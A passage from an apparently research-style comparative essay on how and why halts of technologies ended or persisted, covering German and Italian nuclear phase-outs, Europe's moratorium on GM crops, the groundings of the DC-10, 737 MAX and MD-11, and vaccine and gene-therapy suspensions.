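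Eight countries and two dates are limited evidence for so broad a conclusion. Koopmans and Duyvendak admit that Britain fits poorly, because its programme shrank mainly through the industry's own troubles. Italy is a bigger problem for their argument, because opinion there had already swung by 70 points in 1987, before the country had given up its last plants. The swing can't simply have been a response to the closures. Hofrichter and Reif (1990), in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community*, also found that Chernobyl had a clear and lasting effect on attitudes in every country they studied. Both findings can be true if the accident moved opinion everywhere while national politics determined who protested and who gave way.

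In November 1987, Italy held a referendum on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). One question concerned the state's power to choose a site when the local authorities would not, and none was about closing a working plant. The government nonetheless treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its plants. France kept building reactors under a programme that its government had launched after the 1973 oil crisis without a parliamentary debate.

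### Germany after Fukushima

Germany had already decided once to give up nuclear power, when a government of Social Democrats and Greens wrote a phase-out into law in 2002. According to DW, Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU) and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in September 2010, which put the last closure in 2036, and five states led by opposition parties challenged the extension in the Constitutional Court in February 2011, a month before the earthquake in Japan.

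That was on Friday 11 March. On Saturday more than 60,000 people demonstrated in Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg, where a state election was two weeks away. The organisers had scheduled the protest long before the accident, but the turnout was far larger than expected, the World Socialist Web Site (2011) reported. On Monday Merkel suspended the extension for three months, saying "we cannot go on as if nothing had happened". At first she named only the two oldest reactors for closure, according to Global Issues' *Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (2011). By Tuesday the number was seven. An eighth was already off the grid, according to BASE, the federal nuclear waste office.

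Despite the moratorium, the Greens doubled their share of the vote in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March and ended the CDU's control of the state, which it had led since 1953, according to World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state*. The next day the CDU's general secretary said he expected most of the seven reactors to stay shut, the Associated Press (2011) reported. The moratorium still had two months to run, and the safety checks were unfinished.

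On 30 May, the coalition agreed to abandon nuclear power by 2022. It relied on a report from an ethics commission, which had concluded that Germany could manage without restarting the seven reactors. Parliament approved the phase-out on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. Eight reactors would stay shut, six more would close by the end of 2021 and the last three by the end of 2022, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Germany Votes to Dump Nuclear Power*. Earlier governments had planned the same final date, as World Nuclear News reported in *Last decade of German nuclear power*. Merkel had reversed their decision only six months before Fukushima, so the law, the timetable and the parties willing to vote for them already existed, which helps explain how quickly she changed course.

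Germany kept to its timetable for closing its reactors for eleven years, then closed the last three on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late. Chancellor Olaf Scholz had extended their operation in October 2022, when Russian gas was running short, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*.

The courts found the original moratorium unlawful. RWE, which owned the two reactors at Biblis, sued, and in February 2013 the higher administrative court of Hesse ruled that the state's environment ministry had ordered them shut without giving the company a hearing or meeting the conditions in the nuclear law. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand. The reactors still could not restart, because the phase-out law had already taken away Biblis's right to operate.

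Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in December 2016, but ruled that the state owed the utilities some compensation for electricity the 2002 law had entitled them to produce and for money they had invested in reliance on the 2010 extension. In 2020 the court rejected the government's first compensation scheme. A settlement in March 2021 paid four companies about €2.4 billion, more than half of it to Sweden's Vattenfall, but the utilities never won the right to restart a reactor.

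How much protesters contributed to Germany's phase-out is a matter of judgement. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, guesses that protest raised its probability by 10 to 30 percentage points, based on a few hours' reading for each of several cases. That estimate covers protest in general, and Germany's protesters probably did more by building a party over thirty years than by demonstrating in Stuttgart on one Saturday.

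### The same news elsewhere

Japan never decided to give up nuclear power, even after the accident at Fukushima. In May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one utility to shut its plant at Hamaoka, though he had no legal power to order it. The other reactors stopped one by one for routine inspections, and by custom they could not restart without the consent of the local governor. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and stopped again in 2013. A new regulator issued stricter standards in July 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015.

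Italy had no reactors to close, but Silvio Berlusconi's government was planning new ones, and a referendum on them was due in June 2011. After the Fukushima accident, the government suspended its plans, apparently hoping to make the vote unnecessary, as the Dutch government had made protest pointless in 1986. Italy's highest court of appeal let the vote go ahead, and 94 percent of voters rejected the plans.

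China's cabinet stopped approving new plants on 16 March, a day after Merkel's shutdown, and ordered checks on existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012, after adopting a nuclear safety plan. Britain's chief nuclear inspector saw no reason to curtail the country's reactors, and that summer the government confirmed eight sites for new ones. In France, the Socialists and Greens agreed to cut nuclear power from three-quarters of the country's electricity to half by 2025. François Hollande campaigned on that promise and won the presidency in 2012. Only the Fessenheim plant closed as a result, in 2020, and parliament dropped the target in 2023.

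### What separated the countries that halted

An organised movement helped to close reactors, but West Germany's history shows that it was not enough. In 1986 the country had by far the strongest protests of the four countries that Koopmans and Duyvendak studied, and a state election was due in Lower Saxony within weeks. Yet Helmut Kohl's government closed no reactors. It created a federal environment ministry, which the historian Karena Kalmbach, speaking to Clean Energy Wire, attributes to organisational chaos among the states after Chernobyl. By 2011 the movement's allies had held national office and written a phase-out law, and were defending it in court.

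A sympathetic party in or near power therefore seems to matter more than the size of the protests. But it does not guarantee closures, as France under Hollande and Belgium both show. Belgium's parliament passed a phase-out law in 2003, when Greens sat in the governing coalition, but nuclear plants supplied more than half the country's electricity and later governments repeatedly put off the closures.

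The difficulty in both countries was finding substitutes. Nuclear power supplied about 22 percent of Germany's electricity before the moratorium and about 16 percent after eight reactors shut down, a gap that other plants could fill. France would have had to replace most of its supply. Japan is a partial exception, since it ran for nearly two years without any reactors by burning imported gas and saving electricity, but it treated that as an emergency. Substitutes seem to matter much less when a country is deciding whether to build reactors. Of the eight countries in the table, Denmark depended most on imported energy, yet it rejected nuclear power.

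Elections are better at explaining when governments act than what they finally decide. The vote in Baden-Württemberg is the obvious reason Merkel moved within four days. It can't explain the law she passed in June, because her party had already lost that vote and, as the Associated Press noted, none of the three states still to vote that year had a CDU premier. Elections also gave the Dutch government a reason to postpone its plans in 1986 and Carter a reason to accept a pause. Both decisions concerned reactors that were not yet running.

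Germany in 2011 had an anti-nuclear movement, a party ready to close reactors, substitutes for nuclear power and an election at the same time, so its case can't show which of these were necessary. Comparing countries suggests that a pause on new projects is likely almost anywhere after an accident, even in China, where the government doesn't face voters. Closing working plants is rare, and the countries that did it quickly had a party ready to do it and could manage without the power.

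### How far countries have reversed their halts

Public support for nuclear energy has recovered in the United States. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, found 77 percent in favour and 23 percent against. Governments have also been changing their laws, but getting a reactor running takes much more than a new law.

Japan has gone furthest in restarting reactors. By the end of 2024, it had returned to service 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the Fukushima accident. In January 2026, Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident, after the governor of Niigata consented.

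Belgium's parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out in May 2025. The country had already agreed to run its two newest reactors until 2035, but three older ones closed during 2025 under the old timetable. Italy's cabinet approved a bill that year to permit nuclear power again, almost four decades after the first referendum. Swiss voters had banned new plants in 2017, and in August 2025 their government asked parliament to lift the ban. Neither the Italian nor the Swiss proposal would by itself produce a reactor for many years.

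Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025, as its governing party had long promised. In a referendum that August, about 74 percent of those who voted supported restarting the plant, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate.

The American restarts differ because owners had closed those plants for commercial reasons. In July 2025 the NRC cleared the way for the Palisades plant in Michigan, shut since 2022, to operate again. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is also due to return, because Microsoft has agreed to buy its electricity. It stood idle for six years after the accident at the neighboring reactor, then ran from 1985 until 2019, when its owner closed it as unprofitable.

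Germany has not restarted any of its closed reactors. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers at the Gundremmingen plant in Bavaria, whose last reactor had closed less than four years earlier.

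## How did Europe stop genetically modified crops without an accident?

Nuclear power's worst setbacks followed accidents that the whole world watched, but GM crops had no such accident. A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Most early ones were soya and maize that either made their own insecticide or survived a weedkiller, which helped farmers but made no difference shoppers would notice. Bulk shipments from American farms reached Europe in autumn 1996. Less than three years later, Europe had stopped approving new GM products, though nobody had traced any illness to eating them.

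Europeans had shown little concern at first. British shops had sold cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast since the early 1990s, and two supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995 and 1996. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, reports that shoppers received both products fairly well. Some campaign groups objected, but there was no sustained criticism in the press.

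### Alarms about other things

In March 1996 Britain's health minister announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, had appeared in people. The most likely source was beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE is unrelated to genetic modification, but the government had told people for years that beef was safe, and the GM grain arrived about six months after the government admitted otherwise. Exporters had mixed GM and conventional grain, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained GM grain. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) argues that this lack of choice troubled the wider public more than the environmental damage that activists warned about.

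The next alarm came in February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult animal. According to Gaskell, one British headline celebrated "The World's first", but within a day newspapers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days they had moved on to eugenics and designer babies. Cloning an animal and adding a gene to maize are different techniques with different purposes, but readers who knew little about either could easily take them for parts of one project.

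Only the third alarm involved GM food, and that food was never on sale. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, claimed in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not yet published the work, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* printed a letter from 22 scientists who supported him, and GM food led the British news for seven to ten days, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media*. That May the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work flawed, a day after the British Medical Association had called for an open-ended ban on GM crops and food, according to Farmers Weekly's *Pusztais GM work flawed Royal Society*. Anyone following the news therefore heard two eminent bodies disagree. *Lessons learned from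 the introduction of genetically engineered crops* notes that Pusztai's potatoes never entered the human food chain and that their developers never applied for approval.

Several newspapers had decided to campaign on GM food, and the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Independent on Sunday* did so openly. During the two days when the Pusztai story broke, political journalists wrote 45 percent of the news articles on GM food in the papers that Durant and Lindsey surveyed, and science and technology journalists wrote none. Durant and Lindsey think the letter caused an uproar because BSE and the mixed grain shipments had already made the public so sensitive that a single story of scientific dissent was enough. Their evidence covers only Britain. Some continental governments had banned a GM crop two years earlier, so the British press can't have started Europe's reversal.

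### How far opinion moved

Regular EU surveys recorded the change. Among people with a clear and consistent view of GM food, support for it fell between 1996 and 1999 from 54 to 35 percent in France, from 49 to 19 percent in Greece and from 67 to 47 percent in Britain (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*).

These figures make the swing look larger than it was, because they leave out about half of the people interviewed. By Gaskell's figures, opponents across the EU rose from 39 to 53 percent of those with a clear view. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent. Most of the change therefore came from people who stopped supporting GM food without becoming firm opponents. Politicians and supermarket managers would still have noticed that GM food had lost a third of its supporters.

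### Supermarkets acted before ministers did

Iceland, a small British frozen-food chain whose chief executive was a member of Greenpeace, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. The large chains waited until March 1999, when Marks & Spencer acted, a few weeks after the Pusztai letter. *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling* describes a "domino effect" in which Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco then followed. By the end of that year every British supermarket chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, although the EU had approved those ingredients as safe and no law required the shops to remove them.

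Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry*, explain why retailers dropped GM ingredients so readily. A supermarket that puts its own name on a product takes the blame if customers come to distrust it. Food companies began labelling GM ingredients in 1998, and retailers could keep the label off their own brands by changing the recipe. Substitutes were available, so most shops charged nothing extra for non-GM food. Sainsbury, Marks & Spencer, France's Carrefour, Switzerland's Migros and others formed a consortium to buy non-GM soya and maize, so they didn't have to compete over whose products were purest.

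Shared ownership and shared suppliers then spread the policy to countries where shoppers had not asked for it. Among people with a clear view in 1999, 70 percent in Spain and 75 percent in the Netherlands supported GM food, so national polls would have been little help in predicting what retailers did next. French retailers owned or part-owned three of Spain's largest chains and applied their own policy there, and by early 2000 Spanish food retailers were excluding GM ingredients too. In the Netherlands, the two largest retailers asked their suppliers to label any GM ingredient, and most producers changed their recipes to avoid the label.

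The retailers' halt largely left out animal feed. Most soya and maize goes to feed animals, and keeping GM and conventional grain apart in those quantities was much harder. Some British and French companies tried, but elsewhere shops that had stopped selling food with GM ingredients generally went on selling meat from animals raised on GM feed.

Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the industry's structure was a primary reason the campaign against GM food succeeded. Seed companies sold to farmers, so they had little to fear from shoppers, but the firms that bought the harvest were vulnerable to consumer pressure. Removing the products also seemed to confirm that they had been dangerous. "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," people said in British focus groups that Gaskell's team ran.

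### How five governments blocked approvals

Under the EU's GM law, disputed applications went to a weighted vote among the 15 member governments. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes, so any group of governments with 26 could block it. An emergency clause also let a government provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory if it had reason to think the product was risky. In January 1997, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments opposed. Within two months, Austria and Luxembourg had used the clause to ban it.

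On 24 and 25 June 1999 the EU's environment ministers met to revise the law. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would take steps to suspend all new authorisations until the Commission produced rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, a total of 30, four more than they needed. Seven other governments signed a milder statement, saying they would authorise nothing until it was shown not to harm health or the environment. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither. *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, a document from the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget), reproduces both statements.

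The declarations had no legal force, but sources close to the meeting, quoted in the environmental news report edie's *EU*, said new approvals were very unlikely for about two years. Before the meeting, the EU had authorised only about a dozen GM products.

Thirty votes were enough to deny approval but not to reject an application. When ministers deadlocked, the law let the Commission approve a product alone, as it had with the maize in 1997. The Commission said in 1999 that it did not favour a general suspension, according to *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999), a report from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. But it chose to rewrite the rules rather than force products on unwilling governments. The blockade therefore depended on the Commission's restraint as well as the five governments.

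### The formal end

In 2003 the five governments got the labelling and tracing rules they had asked for, and the rules applied from April 2004. A month later the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import as food, though not for planting. This was the first new approval, almost five years after the June 1999 declarations. The WTO panel's end date of August 2003 is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel.

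The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought the WTO case, and in 2006 they largely won it. The panel found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures, and that six countries had kept national bans without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The EU's environment ministers had already refused to lift the national bans when the Commission proposed it in June 2005 (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2005)).

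The EU eventually gave governments a legal way to keep blocking GM crops. In June 2014, ministers agreed to let countries ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons other than health or the environment, including socioeconomic ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 12 June 2014* (2014). The rule became law in 2015, and more than half of the member states used it. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain, while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares. The only GM crop grown in Europe was an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998, before the blockade.

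### Why the United States carried on

Americans were less hostile to GM food than Europeans, but most still disapproved of it. In a 2002 survey, 89 percent of French people and 55 percent of Americans said that scientifically altering fruit and vegetables was bad (Pew Research Center's *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*). The United States did not stop GM food, so majority disapproval alone is not enough to stop a technology.

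American opponents had fewer places to block GM crops. Three federal agencies reviewed the crops, and states had no vote on approvals. The Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label, so shoppers who wanted to boycott it had no label to go by. Gaskell also stresses timing. By the time the controversy began in Europe, the United States had settled its rules after a long debate, and its farmers had planted millions of acres of GM crops. European governments were still arguing about their rules, and hardly any of their farmers had GM crops to lose.

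Wheat, the exception, suggests that the farmers' stake mattered. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-tolerant wheat after growers in the United States and Canada warned that they would lose customers abroad. Soya and maize growers, by contrast, had already committed themselves to GM crops. Some American food manufacturers, including makers of baby food, switched to non-GM ingredients in response to the European dispute, but the rest of the industry did not follow.

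### Did protest cause the halt?

Campaigners had criticised genetic engineering since the 1980s without much effect, so protest alone can't explain why the halt came when it did. There are three other possible explanations.

The crops offered shoppers no benefit. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of early GM food and finds that people accept risks from biotechnology when they see a substantial benefit. In 1999 only 13 percent of Europeans with a clear view opposed using modified bacteria to make medicines. The industry also promised that GM crops would feed poor countries, and Golden Rice, engineered to supply vitamin A, became the best-known example. That promise persuaded few people whose shops were already full. The lack of benefit to shoppers helps explain why Europeans turned against GM food but not against genetically engineered insulin. It can't explain why only Europe stopped,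 because American shoppers gained no more from the same soya.

Distrust after the beef crisis explains what the shops did better than what the governments did. Britain was the centre of the crisis, and its supermarkets were among the first to act. Yet its government signed neither declaration, and British support for GM food had recovered to 63 percent by 2002 before falling again. Greece was far from the centre of the crisis, but support fell furthest there and never recovered. Europeans were also losing confidence in biotechnology well before March 1996. The share who expected it to improve their lives fell from 50 percent in 1991 to 41 percent in 1999.

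The halt hurt European companies too, which weakens the more cynical reading encouraged by the American complaint, that Europe was protecting its own producers. The maize that Austria banned in 1997 came from Novartis, a Swiss firm, and CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* describes the industry pulling back from Europe. Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed, the largest part of the trade, and its livestock farmers depended on that soya. Farm interests may therefore explain why the halt did not cover those imports, but they are a poor explanation of why it began.

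If governments acted because of public hostility, those whose publics were most hostile beforehand should have taken the hardest line in June 1999. The 1996 survey figures allow a rough test.

| Position in June 1999 | Support for GM food in 1996, among people with a clear view (%) |
|---|---|
| Suspend new approvals | Denmark 43, Greece 49, France 54, Luxembourg 56, Italy 61 |
| Approve nothing without proof of safety | Austria 31, Sweden 42, Germany 56, Belgium 72, Finland 77, Netherlands 78, Spain 80 |
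| Signed neither declaration | Britain 67, Portugal 72, Ireland 73 |

Average support rises from 53 percent in the first group to 62 in the second and 71 in the third, so earlier opinion loosely predicts the outcome. But Austria and Sweden, the most hostile of all, signed only the milder statement. Party politics also helps explain the outcome. Environment ministers made the decision, and in France, Italy and Germany the environment minister was a Green. As with German reactors, a sympathetic party in office helped campaigners in ways that public opinion alone could not.

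Europe probably would not have stopped genetically modified crops without protest. Campaigners and newspapers were the ones who connected mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep to modified soya, and retailers were reacting to boycotts as well as to polls. Activists also tore up experimental crops, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although companies had little reason to test crops that they couldn't get approved. But the campaigners succeeded because retailers could replace the ingredients cheaply and a minority of governments could block approvals. Neither condition held in the United States, where campaigners made similar arguments.

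### New rules for gene editing

Since the EU revised its GM law in 2001, scientists have learned to edit a plant's own genes at chosen points without adding DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 law covered plants made this way. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until it starts to apply on 17 July 2028.

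The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, farmers can grow the plants much like any others, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2, which keeps the old law's risk assessment, authorisation and labelling. National governments can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants that the EU has approved.

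The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat and disease-resistant potatoes among the products already on sale or well advanced outside Europe. Some of these offer consumers a visible benefit, which the first GM crops did not. The new law does not reopen the market to those older crops. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the 2001 rules, and a gene-edited plant can't enter category 1 if its new trait lets it tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide.

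## Why do some halts end in months and others last for years?

The halts of GM crops and German reactors lasted for years or became permanent. Aviation and medical regulators usually halt a product expecting to bring it back, but that can take weeks or years. The DC-10 airliner returned after five weeks and the 737 MAX after 20 months, while Japan's health ministry waited almost nine years before it actively recommended the HPV vaccine again. The size of the danger doesn't explain the difference, since the vaccine's halt was the longest of the three even though the government's own experts had found no reason to suspect it.

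### Two grounded airliners

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 and the pylon that attached it to the wing tore off during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed 271 people on board and two on the ground. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, the airline's mechanics had cracked a fitting by using a forklift to remove and refit the engine and pylon as one piece, a shortcut that was not in the manufacturer's manual. Losing the engine also cut power to the stall warning and severed hydraulic lines, so flaps on the front of the left wing retracted. The pilots followed the procedure for a failed engine and slowed down, not knowing that the damaged wing would stall at that speed.

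The FAA tried narrower measures before it grounded the whole fleet. It ordered inspections of the pylons on 28 May and extended them the next day. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-79-45 and -46* (1979) records that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, telephoned on 2 June to urge further action. The FAA then grounded only the planes that mechanics had serviced using the short cut. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a passengers' association went to court and Judge Aubrey Robinson ordered a full grounding because "all the airlines lose is money", then postponed the order for a day to hear the FAA's case. Meanwhile, mechanics found cracks in two DC-10s that had already passed inspection and had never been serviced with a forklift. On 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval that a design needs to fly.

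The suspension order itself specified that it would last until the FAA's administrator found that the DC-10 met the certification rules, according to the accident report by the NTSB (1979). The FAA opened investigations of the maintenance and the design the next day, had all three reports by 9 July and restored the certificate on 13 July. Before flying again, each plane needed an inspection of the mechanism that drives the wing flaps and a better stall warning. The FAA was reviewing a design it had approved itself, and it finished five months before the NTSB published its conclusions. Locks to stop the flaps retracting became compulsory only in 1982, after two more incidents, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

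Foreign regulators followed the FAA in 1979, but in 2019 they grounded the 737 MAX before it did. China was first, on 10 March, the day a MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed. A Lion Air MAX had crashed less than five months earlier, and the two accidents killed 346 people. By the time the FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, few other regulators still let it fly.

The fault lay in MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to a stall. The FAA (2020) review lists seven safety issues. The first two are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it repeated the command after it reset. Others include how much control MCAS had over the tail, how quickly pilots could be expected to recognise the problem, and how mechanics maintained the system. Boeing had to redesign the software so that two flight computers worked at once. Airlines had to install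 it, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, make a trial flight with each plane and give their pilots new training.

Redesign and testing took up most of the 20 months. According to the FAA's timeline, initial tests of how the new software handled failures ended in November 2019, and certification flights followed in the summer of 2020. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October and received approval 32 days later, which was slightly less time than the whole DC-10 suspension.

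The FAA also had more people to convince. It had certified the plane despite its problems, and in October 2019 a panel with experts from nine foreign authorities reported that the agency had not known enough about what MCAS did. A separate board of specialists who had no part in the original certification reviewed the fixes, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped to test the pilot training. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, flew the plane for two hours before signing the order that ended the grounding. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) calls it the longest grounding of a jetliner in American history. Europe's regulator waited until January 2021 to clear the plane, and Chinese airlines carried no passengers on it until January 2023.

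Some restrictions outlasted the grounding by years. FAA inspectors had taken over the final safety check on each new MAX, and Boeing regained full responsibility for it only in July 2026, according to Funk's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). The FAA did not approve the largest version of the plane until October 2026, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

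Whether a fault lies in maintenance or design doesn't reliably predict how long a grounding will last. The MD-11, the DC-10's successor, was grounded for six months after an accident much like the one in Chicago, which had led to a halt of five weeks. In November 2025, an MD-11 operated by the parcel carrier UPS lost its left engine on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. Investigators found a cracked support, a part that Boeing had warned operators about in 2011. The FAA barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had completed approved inspections and repairs. That condition was clear, but nobody could meet it until Boeing had written the procedures and the FAA had approved them, which didn't happen until May 2026, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026) reported that FedEx had only four of the planes flying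 about two months later.

### Three vaccine scares

On 12 April 1955 the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, made from virus killed with formaldehyde. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysed children. Nearly all of them had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, and the paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. Cutter withdrew its vaccine on 27 April, the day the government asked it to. Some of its batches still contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten, including relatives and neighbours who caught it from vaccinated children.

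The Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, suspended the whole vaccination programme on 7 May so inspectors could visit every manufacturer. He released the first vaccine from another company about a week later, and others followed as their factories passed inspection. The government also tightened its rules on filtering and testing, because clumps of virus had survived the formaldehyde and the safety tests had missed them. Supplies stayed short until the autumn, and Cutter's vaccine never came back. But parents had strong reasons to accept the other companies' vaccines, since polio had struck almost 58,000 Americans in 1952 and usually peaked in summer. Cases fell from 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957.

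European governments paused the AstraZeneca vaccine without knowing whether it had a fault. Denmark stopped using it on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but it could not rule out a link with some very rare clots. Most governments resumed at once, so they needed only an expert judgement on the balance of risks to restart, without any change to the vaccine.

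Evidence of a real fault came after the restart. Researchers identified an immune reaction in which antibodies activate blood platelets, and on 7 April the EMA listed the clots as a very rare side effect. Younger people seemed to be at higher risk from the clots and were certainly at lower risk from Covid, so many governments limited the vaccine to older people. Germany, for example, restarted on 19 March and restricted the vaccine to people over 60 less than two weeks later. Measuring only the one-week pause leaves out this second round of restrictions.

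Japan's halt began with symptoms that nobody could trace to a fault. In March 2013 newspapers reported that a Tokyo schoolgirl had trouble walking after her HPV vaccination, and families who blamed the vaccine for chronic pain and seizures formed a national association. Japan still added the vaccine to its routine schedule in April. On 14 June the health ministry suspended its recommendation until it could give the public adequate information about the reported pain.

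The ministry did not define "adequate". In January 2014 its advisers concluded that the symptoms were probably psychological in origin, but the ministry kept the suspension in place. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee criticised Japan by name in 2015. A survey of about 30,000 young women in Nagoya later found that vaccinated women were no more likely to have the symptoms. By then, dozens of women had sued the government and the manufacturers, which gave officials another reason to avoid a decision. The ministry did not end the suspension until a year after Swedish researchers reported 88 percent less cervical cancer among women vaccinated before age 17.

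### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disease that he controlled with drugs and diet. He volunteered for a gene therapy trial meant to test safety, not to cure him. On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a corrective gene inside a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, and he died four days later.

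The formal halts were fairly narrow. The trial stopped immediately, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the drug company Schering-Plough suspend two other adenovirus trials. In January 2000 the FDA halted all the human gene therapy trials at the Pennsylvania institute, after inspectors found that the team had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers and had treated Gelsinger when his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. Researchers elsewhere told the National Institutes of Health about 691 serious adverse events in similar trials. The rules required them to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39.

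Most of the field could legally carry on, but investors and young researchers drifted away. In 2002, children in a French trial began to develop leukaemia after a gene therapy that had successfully treated their immune deficiency, and the FDA suspended 27 more trials. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017, when it cleared Luxturna, a treatment for a form of blindness. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from Gelsinger's death, because the early techniques also worked poorly. In 2003, China approved a cancer treatment that used an adenovirus, so the scare did not stop the technique everywhere.

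The field recovered largely by replacing the delivery virus that had failed. Luxturna uses adeno-associated virus, a smaller virus that is unrelated to adenovirus and usually provokes a milder immune response. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, returned to laboratory work after the halt. His group discovered the version of adeno-associated virus used in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019.

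### Why the short halts ended

| Halt | Fault | Who judged the restart | Restart condition | How badly users needed it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, US, 1955 | Live virus in one company's batches | Public Health Service | Inspection of each manufacturer | Urgently, before summer | About a week for the first supplier |
| AstraZeneca, Europe, 2021 | Unproven at the restart | EMA and national authorities | A review of benefits and risks | Urgently, in most countries | About a week |
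| DC-10, 1979 | Cracked engine mounts, weak stall warning | FAA | Compliance with certification rules | 138 planes at eight US airlines | 37 days |
| MD-11, 2025 | Cracked engine support | FAA | Approved inspections and repairs | FedEx more than UPS | 6 months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Software, training and maintenance | FAA, with foreign regulators | Seven safety issues, set later | 387 planes worldwide | 20 months |
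| HPV vaccine, Japan, 2013 | None found | Health ministry | "Adequate" information | Little immediate need | Almost 9 years |
| Pennsylvania gene therapy, 1999 | Reaction to the virus, poor oversight | FDA and the university | Satisfying the FDA on safety and oversight | Few patients, no proven benefit | Trial never resumed |

The short halts generally had an identifiable fault, a trusted investigator, a test for restarting and users who needed the product. Seven cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed, particularly since the factors tend to occur together. For instance, identifying the fault makes it much easier to write a test for restarting. But differences within individual cases offer some further evidence.

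The need for the product seems to matter a lot. In April 2021 Danish officials had the same evidence on AstraZeneca's vaccine as their neighbours but dropped it completely, saying that they had the epidemic under control and had other vaccines to use. They said they might have kept it if infections had been surging. UPS and FedEx likewise faced the same FAA ruling on the MD-11, but UPS had already retired its planes. Need may also help to explain why the 737 MAX stayed grounded so long, because the pandemic sharply reduced air travel from March 2020 and airlines had little use for extra aircraft.

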